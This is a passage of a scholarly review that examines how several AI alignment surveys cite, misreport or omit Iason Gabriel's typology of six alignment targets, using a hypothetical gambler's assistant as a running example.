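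Habits make preferences harder to distinguish from intentions. Bratman recognises personal policies, which are intentions to act a certain way whenever a situation recurs, indefinitely, and a man who bets every Friday may well have one. His bank statements would then be evidence of an intention as well as a preference. But interests and values differ much more from intentions. What is good for the man doesn't depend on what he plans, and his partner's claim to half of the savings isn't a state of his mind.

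The wrong heading matters because it obscures Gabriel's objection to stopping at intentions. He objects that intentions can be irrational, misinformed or harmful, which only makes sense as an objection if a system could follow something else. If everything on the list is an intention, the only question is which kind to follow, and an assistant could go wrong only by misunderstanding the man, for example by taking his 5,000 literally or relying too much on past Fridays. On Gabriel's view, the assistant might understand him perfectly and still have good reason not to send the money.

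"Volition", a word Gabriel uses in his introduction, would have been a better heading. He contrasts three views of what AI should be for. A utilitarian would design it to create the greatest happiness for the largest number of people or sentient creatures. A Kantian would govern it by principles that everyone could rationally will to be universal law. The third view is that the main moral task is to align AI with human "instructions, intentions, or desires", which Gabriel groups together as volition. Unlike "intentions", this word fits all three of the targets that Ji and his co-authors name. Gabriel immediately adds, however, that the ability to follow human volition might itself need constraints.

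The survey's sentence credits Gabriel with an analysis of intentions, but his typology is of alignment targets. On He and colleagues' scale for quotation errors, this is a misreported claim, which counts as a major error. A lenient reader might classify it as partial support, since the three names are right and in the right order.

### The three targets that go unnamed

Ji and his co-authors also leave out informed preferences, interests and values. This is a separate fault and, as a matter of quotation, a smaller one, because "such as" and "and so on" show that the list is incomplete. Readers would not conclude that Gabriel distinguishes only three targets. Changing "intentions" to "goals of alignment" would still leave the other three unnamed, and adding their names would still leave all six wrongly described as kinds of intention.

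A newcomer can't tell from "and so on" how the list continues. After a user's orders, wishes and behaviour, the obvious next item is another clue to what the user wants, such as a search history or a tone of voice. Hardly anyone would guess that the list also includes what is good for the user, whether or not they want it, and what the system morally ought to do.

The missing targets are the last three in Gabriel's order, so Ji and his co-authors may have stopped halfway. These targets are also the ones that correct what a person wants, and the hardest to describe as intentions. The full list might have exposed the mistake in the heading, because it would have made moral values a category of intention. Lack of space is a weak excuse, since Korinek and Balwit fitted all six names into a footnote.

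The survey may include one of the missing ideas, informed preferences, under another name. Gabriel defines alignment with expressed intentions as doing "what I intend it to do", whereas Ji and his co-authors write of "underlying wishes". A wish can lie much deeper than an intention. The man intends to bet 500, but his underlying wish may be to win back what he has lost, and if he knew how far behind he was, he might see that another bet is a poor way to do it. An assistant that acted on that wish would hold back the transfer, which is closer to serving his informed preferences than his expressed intention.

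### The four RICE objectives

The next sentence begins with "Concretely" and introduces four objectives of alignment, abbreviated as RICE:

- Robustness means that the system works reliably in varied circumstances, including under attack.
- Interpretability means that people can understand the system's reasoning and that the system does not conceal it.
- Controllability means that people can direct the system and intervene when they need to.
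- Ethicality means that the system keeps to moral and other social norms.

Ji and his co-authors describe these as intermediate objectives in the service of alignment, not as ends in themselves.

The four objectives don't make Gabriel's targets any more concrete, despite the word "Concretely". Gabriel asks what a system's behaviour should match, whereas robustness and interpretability concern how dependably it does so and whether anyone can tell. An assistant could be robust in following the man's instructions or in protecting his interests. Ji and his co-authors include the correctness of the system's objective under robustness, but they don't say what makes an objective correct, and any of the six targets could serve as the standard.

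The research that the survey cites for controllability is about human oversight and corrigibility, which means that a system does not resist being shut down or having its goals changed. Controllability is therefore different from alignment with instructions, though the two may sound alike. People would want an off switch on an assistant whatever its target was, and they might want it most on one that acted for their own good against their wishes.

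Of the four RICE objectives, ethicality comes closest to matching one of Gabriel's six targets, because his "values" also concern what a system morally ought to do. But Ji and his co-authors base it on other sources, including work on ethical frameworks for AI and on bias against particular groups. When they compare RICE with its alternatives, they discuss Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the FATE principles (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics), and the standard that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, but they don't mention Gabriel's typology. Their citation of Gabriel is ceremonial, since all four objectives and the reasons for them would remain without it.

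The typology could have helped Ji and his co-authors with conflicts between the four RICE objectives, which they list in no particular order and with no rule for choosing between them. When the man orders a transfer from the joint savings, controllability is a reason to carry out the order and ethicality is a reason not to. Gabriel's proposal that human direction should operate within moral limits would at least make ethicality the limit on controllability. Ji and his co-authors seem to agree with him in practice, though they don't take the argument for this from him. Under robustness, they write that an aligned language model ought to refuse requests to behave harmfully, which means that they don't want a system to carry out every intention of its user.

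A table in the survey matches research methods to the objectives they serve. It groups inverse reinforcement learning with several other ways of learning a policy and lists controllability as their only secondary objective. For cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, it lists controllability as the primary objective and the other three as secondary. The typology would also have helped here, by showing that both methods inherit the problems of revealed preferences.

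The same table lists controllability and ethicality as the primary objectives of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. Those judgements could reflect different targets among the six. A rater comparing two answers may pick the one they like, the one that best carries out the request, or the one they think is morally right. These may not be the same answer, since a rater could like a flattering answer but think the other is morally right.

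### The second citation

A few pages later, in discussing the boundaries of alignment, Ji and his co-authors write that AI systems should align with "value-neutral human preferences", such as intentions for a system to carry out tasks, and also with moral and ethical considerations. They call these efforts "value alignment" and cite Gabriel again, both his 2020 paper and his later chapter with Ghazavi.

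Intentions are now an example of preferences, whereas in section 1.2.2 revealed preferences were a category of intentions. Both can be right only if the two words mean the same thing. Ji and his co-authors most likely use "intention" and "preference" loosely for whatever people want from a machine, a looseness that Gabriel's typology is meant to prevent. If so, the first passage is carelessly worded and doesn't reflect a considered view about how the targets relate.

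The citation only partly supports the term. Gabriel's 2020 paper uses "value alignment" for the whole problem, whereas Ji and his co-authors use it only for work that involves morality. They note in a footnote that other people use it for alignment in general, but they don't count Gabriel among them. Gabriel's chapter with Ghazavi, which argues for values as the target, fits their meaning better.

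Still, the contrast between preferences and ethics restores a point that the first passage lost, that alignment involves more than satisfying the user. But it doesn't explain where a person's own good belongs. It still leaves out the gambler who harms nobody else but wrongly believes he is ahead, because his mistake is hardly a moral one.

Calling preferences value-neutral also makes the division look easier than it is. Moving 500 from one account to another is a plain task for an assistant, and it becomes a moral matter only because half the money belongs to someone else. Ji and his co-authors allow for this elsewhere by saying that human preferences include both value-laden and value-neutral ones, but an assistant would still have to work out which kind it had.

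The pages that follow don't cover the last part of Gabriel's paper, though it would have fit naturally there. In their summary of RICE, Ji and his co-authors define ethicality partly as keeping to "global moral standards". But they later cite the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's view that modern society has no unified standard of value, and concede that universally consistent human values may not exist. They look for common ground in social psychology, including the work of Shalom Schwartz, who used questionnaires in 20 countries to identify ten values that people recognise across cultures, but they warn that such findings may not hold for other times and places.

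Even if the findings did hold, people can recognise the same values without agreeing on what a machine should do. Two people who both value security and tradition may still disagree about gambling. Gabriel looks for a fair procedure for handling such disagreements. Ji and his co-authors discuss social choice, one of the procedures Gabriel considers, but they credit him only with a term, and removing the citation would not change how they divide the subject.

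### What can be said for the passage

The first passage is defensible in context. Ji and his co-authors had just quoted two definitions centred on intention, and they wanted to show that the word is not clear enough to define alignment by itself. Gabriel is a good source for this point, since he quotes the question from Leike and colleagues for a similar purpose. Perhaps "breaks down intentions" was meant as shorthand for separating the various things people mean by "human intentions".

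Other researchers also use the word broadly. *How Systems Treat Intent* has a category of implicit intent. In the extreme case, a system infers this intent from behaviour that the person never addressed to it, which comes close to revealed preferences. So the broad sense can cover all three of the targets that Ji and his co-authors name and, read generously, might also cover what a person would want if better informed. It can't cover what is good for people regardless of what they want, or what a system owes to third parties. The defence therefore works for the three named targets but fails for the rest of the list, which the survey leaves as "and so on".

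The survey's focus on methods also counts in its favour. Readers can follow an explanation of adversarial training without knowing the six targets, and the mistake about Gabriel does not make the chapters on feedback or interpretability any less accurate. This focus is a good reason to give him only one sentence, but it doesn't excuse the error in that sentence, because "Gabriel distinguishes intentions from five other possible goals" would have taken no more room.

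The survey is most likely to mislead the newcomers it is meant for. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2024) describe *对齐的理论、技术与评估(Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment)*, a shorter overview in Chinese built on the same four objectives, as friendly to beginners. Its abstract refers readers to the English survey for more detail. Someone who follows that advice and has never read Gabriel will have no reason to suspect that he treats intentions as only one option, and an unsatisfactory one.

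## The Microsoft Research Asia survey: three levels in place of six targets

Ji and his co-authors gave one sentence to Gabriel's account of what AI systems could be aligned with, while Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023) devoted a whole survey to the subject, *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values*. All five worked at Microsoft Research Asia, and they write about "big models", meaning large language models and similar systems trained on vast amounts of data. They say that researchers have developed many methods of alignment but have not fully discussed "what to align with". This is Gabriel's question, but they never mention his typology. They instead divide the goals of alignment into three levels: human instructions, human preferences and human values.

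### What each level contains

Alignment with instructions means enabling a model to complete the diverse tasks people give it. Yao and colleagues regard this as basic competence, which produces "narrowly defined correct results". A newly pre-trained model has only learned to predict the next piece of text, so developers train it further on examples that each contain an instruction, an input and the right output. Much of the work Yao and colleagues review made these collections of examples larger and more varied. Natural Instructions covered 61 tasks in 2021, Super-NaturalInstructions covered 1,616 a year later, and OPT-IML Bench reached 1,991. At this level, researchers test a model on tasks they held back from training, set it exam questions, or have a stronger model compare its answers with another model's.

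At the preferences level, the model should carry out the task in the way people like best, since a correct answer can still be curt, hard to read or offensive. Yao and colleagues mainly mean implicit or generic preferences, such as for well-organised answers and a friendly style. People write example answers for some of the training data, as they did for the 13,000 instructions used in OpenAI's InstructGPT. More often, they compare or rank a model's outputs, which is easier than writing good ones. Developers then train a reward model on the comparisons to score new outputs. Evaluations at this level include tests of truthfulness, social bias and toxic language, as well as human ratings and the reward model's scores.

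Values, the most advanced level, concern what is good or bad and what ought to be done, from the standpoint of "the whole human collective". Because values are abstract, developers write them down as principles. Some use the standard that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless (HHH). Others use social norms, written as rules of thumb about everyday situations. One team took its norms from a children's comic strip, *Goofus & Gallant*. A few draw on theories from social science, such as Schwartz's ten basic values.

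Developers can train a model on behaviour that fits such principles or show it the principles directly. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and rewrites its harmful answers using a written list of principles, and is then trained on the revised answers. Researchers evaluate a model's values with safety tests, moral judgements about everyday situations, and questionnaires designed for people, such as the World Values Survey.

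Yao and colleagues present the three levels as an evolution in people's expectations, from surface conformity with instructions to stable, intrinsic values. The dates of the works they review do not support this order. Social Chemistry 101, ETHICS and Moral Stories, all datasets at the values level, appeared in 2020, a year before Natural Instructions. Researchers were also using human comparisons to train models to summarise texts in 2020. The three levels make more sense as a ranking by ambition than as a sequence in time, although the early moral datasets mostly taught models to judge people's actions, and training a large model with a written list of principles came later, with Constitutional AI in 2022.

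### Where the six targets went

The table matches each of Gabriel's targets with the nearest part of the survey.

| Gabriel's target | Nearest level | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Instructions | Following one person's order becomes the ability to do many tasks |
| Expressed intentions | None | The gap between what people say and what they mean has no place |
| Revealed preferences | Preferences | The general tastes of raters replace one person's conduct |
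| Informed preferences | None | Nothing corrects a choice for missing facts or poor reasoning |
| Interests | Values | One person's good becomes part of everyone's welfare |
| Values | Values | The moral view of an individual or society becomes a set of principles for all humanity |

The instructions level covers some of what Gabriel means by intentions, because a model often has to work out what a user meant before it can do a task correctly. But combining instructions and intentions in one level leaves no way to state his objection to literal obedience.

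The preferences level also differs from revealed preferences, although both involve behaviour. Gabriel means the behaviour of the person the system serves, while Yao and colleagues mean mostly the behaviour of the model, whose outputs raters compare and choose between. Those choices do reveal preferences, but the raters are usually not the people who will use the model.

In the survey, preferences and values often differ only in whether someone has written them down. Yao and colleagues give "no offensive content" as an example of a generic preference, but avoiding offence is also part of being harmless, which they class as a value. They explain that by preferences they mean only those not already summarised as value principles. They also place at the values level a project in which annotators chose the more helpful and less harmful answer according to their own understanding of those words,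 although these annotators were comparing outputs, as at the preferences level.

On Gabriel's view, writing a preference down does not make it a value. A man could give his assistant an explicit rule to hide his betting from his partner, but the rule would still express only what he wants.

Yao and colleagues touch on informed preferences only once, when they explain that a "helpful" model should revise ill-informed requirements. This would help a user who has his facts wrong, but they put it under values and do not develop it into a separate goal.

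Interests reappear in the definition of values. Yao and colleagues posted two versions of the survey, on 23 August and 4 September 2023, and the definition has two wordings. In one, developers align models with the value principles. In the other, models should apply the principles in ways that "maximize the welfare of all humans". Yao (2023) repeats the welfare wording in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that October, so it was not just a drafting slip.

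This definition leaves out justice and rights, so it comes close to the sum of well-being that Gabriel contrasts with values. The principles that Yao and colleagues review are broader than their definition; the ETHICS dataset, for instance, covers justice, virtue and duty as well as utilitarianism. But a reader who relied only on the definition would take values to mean the sum of everyone's interests.

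### The bet at three levels

The three levels can't separate what a user typed from what he meant. When the man who meant 500 typed 5,000 for a transfer from savings he shares with his partner, the instructions level has the assistant make a transfer, but its definition doesn't settle which sum is correct. That depends on which output the training examples treat as right.

At the preferences level, the assistant would probably add a clear confirmation, and it might question an unusually large sum because most raters would want it to. His habit of betting 500 every Friday would not affect its response, because the raters have never seen his bank statements. An assistant aligned with his revealed preferences would have relied on that record.

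At the values level, an assistant that maximises welfare probably doesn't transfer the savings. It could have three different reasons for this. The man might stop betting if he knew how much he had lost, the bet might be bad for him even if he knew, or the money might not be his alone to spend. Gabriel's targets separate these reasons, which can lead to different decisions. If the man studied his losses, still wanted to bet and had his partner's agreement, only his interests would count against the transfer.

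An assistant that maximizes total welfare can also override the partner's claim to half of the savings. It would take the money without asking if the man gained more from paying off a ruinous debt than his partner lost.

### One citation, and where the levels came from

Yao and colleagues cite Gabriel once, in the introduction. They write that aligning big models with humans has become a popular topic that "stimulates many research efforts", and give his paper and one other as examples. The citation is ceremonial, since neither the three levels nor the arguments for them depend on it. It is also redundant, because the other paper would support the sentence just as well. But it doesn't misquote Gabriel, because Yao and colleagues, unlike Ji and his co-authors, attribute no account of the targets to him.

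The other paper, *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), which Gabriel co-wrote, names all six of his targets in one sentence. It reports him as concluding that societal values, or rather beliefs about them, may be the most appropriate target. This is slightly narrower than his own definition, which allows an individual's moral view as well as a society's. So Yao and colleagues call the question neglected, but both works they cite at this point discuss it. Gabriel mainly had agents trained by reinforcement learning in mind, whereas Yao and colleagues are asking about big models. They could point to this difference in reply, but his definitions don't depend on how developers train a system.

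One of Gabriel's ideas may have reached the survey indirectly. Yao and colleagues cite Kenton and colleagues for the point that different goals call for different methods and have different consequences. Kenton and colleagues make a similar point while reporting Gabriel's doubts about the simple thesis that engineers can load the values later, with the example that data for one target may be more expensive or less reliable than data for another. This idea, which is separate from the typology, helps Yao and colleagues explain why goals deserve a survey.

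Yao and colleagues' own account suggests that their three levels came from grouping existing research rather than from Gabriel's list. The levels do resemble a shortened version of his list, with instructions first, preferences in between and values last. But immediately after citing his paper, Yao and colleagues write that "most existing literature falls into three categories", which they distinguish by training data: demonstrations of tasks, feedback on pairs of outputs, and written principles. In their conclusion, they again describe the levels as groups of goals found in the literature.

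The survey also gives different reasons from Gabriel's for moving from one level to the next. It goes beyond preferences because a model learns general patterns poorly from a limited number of comparisons, and because biased or contradictory raters make the model's behaviour unstable. Gabriel's objections concern harmful, malicious and adaptive preferences, not the quality of training data. Someone condensing his argument would probably have kept at least one of these objections.

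Sorting training methods can produce similar categories without drawing on Gabriel. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, organises its alignment chapter around instruction alignment and human preference alignment because both approaches are widely used. The book came out after the survey, so it isn't independent evidence of how the levels arose, but it shows that the two lower levels follow naturally from the methods. Yao and colleagues most likely built all three levels from the training literature.

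### The 2024 survey

Three of the five authors, Jing Yao, Xiaoyuan Yi and Xing Xie, also co-wrote *On the Essence and Prospect* (Wang, Duan et al., 2024), a survey of alignment methods that draws more fully on Gabriel. The survey credits him with the division between the normative and technical parts of the problem, then cites him for a list of goals that range from "instructions, intentions, preferences, to interest, values and so on".

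The list again includes intentions and interests, as separate goals. It combines revealed and informed preferences as "preferences", so readers can't see that the first follow people's choices and the second correct them. The words "and so on" show that the list is incomplete, so this is an omission rather than a misquotation. Wang and colleagues define none of the goals and give none of Gabriel's objections.

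They use his division of the problem more than his list of goals. The division supports their complaint that most researchers work on methods and neglect the choice of goal. After that paragraph, they arrange the field by technique: reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning, and methods that steer a model without retraining it. These chapters would be the same without the list of goals. A footnote refers readers who want more on alignment goals to the 2023 survey, which uses three levels instead of six targets.

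Just before the list, Wang and colleagues give a formal definition of alignment that makes no distinction between the targets. A human H and an AI system A each have a utility function, U, which assigns a number to every action y. A is aligned with H if, for any two actions, U_H(y₁) > U_H(y₂) implies U_A(y₁) > U_A(y₂). In other words, whenever the human ranks one action above another, the system does too. They measure misalignment by the average difference between the two sets of comparisons:

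L = E |[U_H(y₁) − U_H(y₂)] − [U_A(y₁) − U_A(y₂)]|

Here E is the average over pairs of actions. Wang and colleagues explain U_H as what the human wants, and add that utility functions act as "a sort of values". If the man would rather bet the joint savings than leave them alone, a perfectly aligned assistant has the same preference, and L is zero. The formula would work equally well if U_H represented what he would want if better informed, or what is good for him. Gabriel asks which of these rankings U_H should represent, a choice that must be made before the formula can be applied.

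Near the end, Wang and colleagues argue that models aligned with instructions or preferences still have not learned what "good" behaviour truly is. They call for goals based on ethics, theories of value and the well-being of society. This repeats the 2023 survey's argument, placing values above instructions and preferences and counting well-being as a value.

### Sorting methods and choosing a goal

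One defence of the three levels is that they describe what developers were actually doing. Yao and colleagues sorted dozens of datasets, training methods and tests, and their classification has no category for what users would want if fully informed or for what is objectively good for a particular user. There was no training work on either target for them to review. The nearest thing to training on informed preferences was a set of proposals to help people judge answers they couldn't assess alone, for example by having two AI systems debate in front of them. In 2021, Kenton and colleagues noted that researchers had tried these proposals only in toy domains. Even if the proposals worked, they would inform the people rating the answers, not the users whose preferences are the target.

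The defence doesn't explain why intentions are missing. InstructGPT is a main example of the preferences level, but Wang and colleagues describe it as an attempt to align a model with the user's intentions. They add that the purpose was to meet the HHH standard, which the 2023 survey classes under values. So, by the group's own descriptions, a single project used preferences as training data to pursue both intentions and values. The levels seem to fit the data developers train on better than the goals they pursue.

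The defence does not cover the survey's recommendation either. Yao and colleagues aim to identify the "most essential" goal (also the "most appropriate" one in the first version), and they propose intrinsic human values as the promising candidate. An inventory can leave out goals that nobody has trained a model to pursue, but a comparison meant to find the best goal needs to include the serious alternatives. In their comparison, values receive a tick in all three columns, for basic ability, benefits to people and safety, while instructions receive one only for basic ability. Informed preferences and interests would have been stronger competitors.

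Aligning AI to informed preferences might answer one of the main complaints against ordinary preferences, that raters are biased and contradict themselves, without appealing to morality. Aligning it to interests would protect users from their own bad choices. Some relevant data already existed, since the World Values Survey, which Yao and colleagues list as a way to evaluate values, has a category of questions on happiness and well-being. Gabriel counts people's beliefs about their well-being as part of the evidence for what is good for them, though answers to a questionnaire wouldn't establish it.

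Yao and colleagues' recommendations also go beyond what developers have tried. They suggest Schwartz's theory as a possible basis for a value system, although they note that nobody has investigated how its values relate to the risks of big models. They could have discussed informed preferences and interests in the same chapter on future research.

Yao and colleagues write that a harmless model should reject dangerous requests even if this leaves the user dissatisfied. Such a model gives up some obedience and some user satisfaction for a principle, yet the row of ticks for values also suggests that each level keeps everything the lower ones offer. Gabriel's typology makes the trade-off clear because it presents the targets as alternatives.

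Yao and colleagues may still be right to prefer values, and Gabriel also favours principles, because they can place moral limits on what people direct a machine to do. Yao and colleagues mainly argue that explicit principles would generalise to new situations, give steadier behaviour and be easier to interpret than a mass of examples. Engineers can test this, and it may well be true, but any clear set of principles would have these advantages, whatever it required. A written rule that the assistant must always obey the account holder would also be general, stable and easy to interpret, but an assistant following it would send the partner's money to the bookmaker.

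## Surveys that use other lists of goals

Yao and colleagues cited Gabriel's 2020 paper once, in passing. Other surveys don't cite it and give their own lists of alignment targets. Leaving the paper out is not a quotation error, because the scale from He and colleagues grades what a text claims about a work it cites, and these surveys make no claim about Gabriel's paper.

A survey may omit the typology because its authors don't know it, because they know it but set it aside, or because their question doesn't require it. A reference list rarely shows what authors knew, but a reader can more easily judge whether they needed the typology. If a survey refers to preferences, the reader can substitute another of the six targets, such as interests, and check whether the conclusions still hold.

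### Helpful, honest and harmless

In *Large Language Model Alignment*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2023) define alignment as making an AI system's objectives match human values. This covers both the outer objectives, which designers set for training, and the inner objectives, which the system comes to pursue. They admit the definition is imprecise because it doesn't say what human values are.

Besides the definition they use, Shen and colleagues quote Wiener on the machine's purpose, Russell on human values, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who calls a system aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. They also mention Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. In Gabriel's terms these are different targets, and Yudkowsky's comes close to informed preferences. Shen and colleagues say the definitions vary because the field is young and has not yet agreed on its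 terms.

They also raise some of Gabriel's normative questions. In explaining why it is hard to choose a training objective, they ask whether a model should match every dimension of human values, and whether it should match every culture or only some. But when they come to the goals themselves, they put a thorough discussion of human values "beyond the scope of this survey". They adopt three goals that researchers at the AI company Anthropic set out in 2021, known as HHH:

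- Helpful: the model performs a harmless task, or answers a harmless question, as concisely, efficiently and clearly as possible.
- Honest: it gives accurate information, says how uncertain that information is, and does not misrepresent its own abilities or internal states.
- Harmless: it politely refuses harmful requests, and produces no harmful content whatever the input.

The HHH criteria are qualities of a model's answers, whereas Gabriel's six targets are possible bases for deciding what the model should do. If two people disagree about whether an answer was helpful, a target specifies what would settle the matter, such as what the user typed, what he meant, or what is good for him, but HHH does not. When the man types 5,000 but means 500, sending 5,000 is helpful if the target is his instruction, and sending 500 is helpful if the target is his intention. If the target is his interests,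 the most helpful answer may be to suggest a monthly limit.

The word "harmless" leaves a similar gap. Helpfulness covers only harmless tasks, so the assistant must work out whether the transfer is harmful, and to whom. The bet may harm the man, who is losing money he needs, and it may wrong his partner, who owns half of the savings. An assistant that considers only harm to the man could make the transfer once he shows he can afford to lose, but one that also considers his partner's rights would still need the partner's consent.

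Honesty has no counterpart among Gabriel's six targets, so HHH is not a shortened version of his list. A man who dislikes bad news may prefer a flattering account of his betting. An assistant that served this preference would give him one, but an honest assistant would not. A developer could use both lists, using one of the targets to decide about the transfer and honesty to limit what the assistant may say about it. This limit is modest because the definition of honesty covers only the information a model gives, so the assistant wouldn't have to volunteer that the man is 20,000 behind.

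Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness (HHH) suit a survey of methods because researchers can test for them. The survey's chapter on evaluation covers factuality, ethics, toxicity and stereotypes, which are mostly matters of honesty and harmlessness. A test for informed preferences would have to establish what each user would want if they knew all the facts.

HHH, however, leaves open which answers count as helpful, so somebody still has to decide this in training. Shen and colleagues explain that RLHF uses human preferences as a proxy for human values, which means the raters decide through their preferences. They also describe the basic idea of RLHF as a combination of inverse reinforcement learning and ordinary reinforcement learning. RLHF therefore has the same problem as inverse reinforcement learning, where many different wants can explain the same choices.

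The survey does not cite Gabriel. But where it turns to HHH, it cites Kenton and colleagues, who list all six targets, for the idea of language models as agents. This doesn't prove that the list was noticed, since people often cite a paper without taking in every sentence. The survey openly sets aside the subject of human values, but there is no sign that the typology was considered and rejected. The typology is relevant to the survey because replacing "human values" with "what users want" in its definition would change which systems count as aligned.

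### Preferences and values in feedback learning

Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, directly criticise goals like HHH. They reviewed 95 papers that use human feedback to steer language models. They searched titles in two large archives for keywords and then followed up references, which makes their survey more systematic than a narrative one. In a trial on 70 papers, two of the researchers agreed on 82 percent of inclusion decisions.

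They argue that helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness are unobjectionable only because they are abstract. They call such words "empty signifiers", a term from Claude Lévi-Strauss and Ernesto Laclau for words that people view favourably but understand differently. Choosing one of Gabriel's targets would not fully answer this criticism, because two people could agree that an assistant should serve the gambler's interests and still disagree about whether a weekly bet harms him.

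Kirk and colleagues mainly use two terms, preferences and values. They coded each paper for which of the two it uses, how it defines them, and what theory, if any, lies behind the definition. They note that people usually understand values as stronger than preferences, so users may mind more when a model conflicts with their values, but they found no such order in the literature. Some papers use "preferences" to mean usefulness for a task, others to mean taste in style, and others to mean principles of behaviour. Some use "values" to mean socially acceptable behaviour, and others to mean decisions that are unlikely to cause harm.

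The 22 papers from 2014 to 2019 tried to match human preferences in tasks such as machine translation and dialogue, and none aimed at human values. Most treated these preferences as stable and widely shared. The 50 later papers on training large language models fall roughly into two groups, one aiming for text that is good for society and the other for more capable models or output that people like better. HHH belongs to both groups, which is one reason Kirk and colleagues find the boundary between preferences and values unclear.

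Kirk and colleagues also point out an odd use of "intention". The paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT distinguishes explicit intentions, such as following instructions, from implicit ones, such as staying truthful and avoiding harm. Kirk and colleagues equate the explicit intentions with helpfulness and the implicit ones with honesty and harmlessness. This use stretches the word, because a user who asks for a cruel joke does not implicitly intend the model to avoid cruelty. Ji and his co-authors stretched it similarly when they made intentions the heading for several targets.

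Gabriel's typology would have been useful to Kirk and colleagues, who ask for clearer definitions so that researchers know what they are aligning models to. In his typology, a taste in style is a preference, and a belief about acceptable behaviour is a value. He also includes what a person would want if better informed and what is good for that person, neither of which fits easily under the two terms that Kirk and colleagues compare.

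Their references do not include Gabriel's 2020 paper, but they do include two others he co-authored, one on participatory AI and one on a DeepMind dialogue agent. They had therefore come across his name, but may not have known the typology. They reviewed only papers with experiments, datasets or models, so a work of philosophy like his could not have been among the 95. They could still have used it as background, as they used Laclau.

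Without relying on Gabriel, they reach a similar view of how to choose values. They suggest drawing on human rights law, much as he looks to human rights. They add that it is dangerous for small independent groups to make moral judgements with broad effects on society. Most of the papers they surveyed raise this concern because they relied on fewer than 100 people to guide or evaluate a model, and in one of them 20 people supplied 80 percent of the feedback.

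### Surveys of technique

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* uses two headings, instruction alignment and human preference alignment, which name families of training methods. Students can learn how either family works without knowing whether the preferences are informed, so the typology is largely irrelevant to the chapter.

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, deal only with preferences, but with those of each individual user. They write the goal as a reward function r(x, y, u), which scores how well the answer y to a prompt x satisfies the preferences of user u. For each user, developers look for the policy π, or way of answering, that has the highest expected score:

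π*ᵤ = arg max E[r(x, y, u)]

Their examples mostly concern tone, style and level of expertise. An expert and a beginner may want different explanations of a concept, and one person may want different styles on different occasions. Developers can meet these preferences by training separate parameters for each user, training one model to respond to a description of the user, or adjusting the output of a finished model. Because a single user gives little feedback, developers often pool feedback from people with similar preferences.

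Xie and colleagues distinguish predicting what users will do from giving them what they prefer. They say the two sometimes go together, as in product recommendation, where behaviour is strongly correlated with preferences. Their distinction is close to Gabriel's doubts about revealed preferences, but they don't ask whether a preference is informed or whether satisfying it is good for the user. Their stated aim is greater user satisfaction.

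The formula therefore favours whichever answer satisfies the gambler. His partner counts only if they are also a user, and in that case the formula gives two policies, one tailored to each of them, but no rule for a joint account.

This survey doesn't cite Gabriel either, but the omission matters little to its classification of methods. If developers redefined r as a measure of how good an answer is for the user, they would still have to choose between separate parameters and a description in the prompt. Redefining r would matter more for evaluation. Xie and colleagues report that most tests rely on fixed rules or on a language model that judges answers while playing a user with a given personality. The language model simulates the user's satisfaction, but testing whether answers serve users' interests would require evidence about how their lives go.

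Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, studies how developers produce the data for alignment. Song assumes an "oracle" reward r*(x, y) that reflects human preferences, with no separate term for the user, and describes alignment as finding the policy that maximises

E[r*(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

The second term penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference model, and β sets the size of the penalty. Nobody has access to the oracle, so developers approximate it in three stages. They generate candidate answers, have people or other models judge them, and convert the judgements into a form a training algorithm can use.

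One principle Song draws from this work is that alignment optimises "margins induced by data, not abstract preferences", where a margin is the gap between a better answer and a worse one. The principle is about training, not ethics, but it matters for Gabriel's question because the model learns only from what the judges recorded, whatever target the developers have in mind.

The raters' instructions may therefore do more to determine the alignment target than any definition in a paper's introduction. Kirk and colleagues found that under some guidelines raters must work out what the writer of a prompt intended, while under others they may interpret words such as "helpful" as they see fit. Raters could just as well be asked what the gambler would want if he had seen his bank statements, or whether the transfer would be fair to his partner.

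Most of Song's advice holds for any target. Models that judge answers tend to favour long ones, the first one they see, and those from their own model family, and these are mistakes whatever the target. The choice of target matters for Song's claim that the judge's reliability sets an upper limit on the quality of alignment. A reliable judge agrees with the oracle, and the oracle's score for sending the 500 depends on whether that score reflects the man's wishes or his interests. Song's statement of the problem doesn't mention Gabriel, and a survey of data pipelines can reasonably leave the choice of target to others.

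### Three forms of pluralism and three kinds of group

A model that serves many people has to deal with their disagreements. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, ask what a model should do with disagreement and whose judgements should define success. They collected 70 works that were public by 14 October 2026. For what a model should do, they use three forms of pluralism from earlier research:

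- In Overton pluralism, the model presents the range of views that people support on an issue.
- In steerable pluralism, it faithfully follows a perspective that someone specifies, such as that of a country or a role.
- In distributional pluralism, it gives each answer about as often as the people in question do.

They cross these with three kinds of group: a whole population, a country or region singled out for comparison, and a subgroup defined by social or demographic attributes. Only 29 of the 70 works specified both a form of pluralism and a real group of people. Some of the 29 belong in more than one cell, which gives 38 entries.

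| Form of pluralism | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The counts depend on the judgement of a single coder. Wu and Bodhwani also warn that an empty cell means only that their search found no work that met their criteria.

The choice of group matters because a model can be right about a population and wrong about everyone in it. In their example, two groups of equal size choose an option 80 and 20 percent of the time. A model that reverses the two figures still predicts 50 percent for the population, which is exactly right, but it is 60 percentage points out for each group. For distributional pluralism they write the aim as

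P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where P_M is how often the model gives answer y to question x, P_H is how often people give it, and g is the group. The formula makes explicit whose answers count, but leaves open what kind of answers they are.

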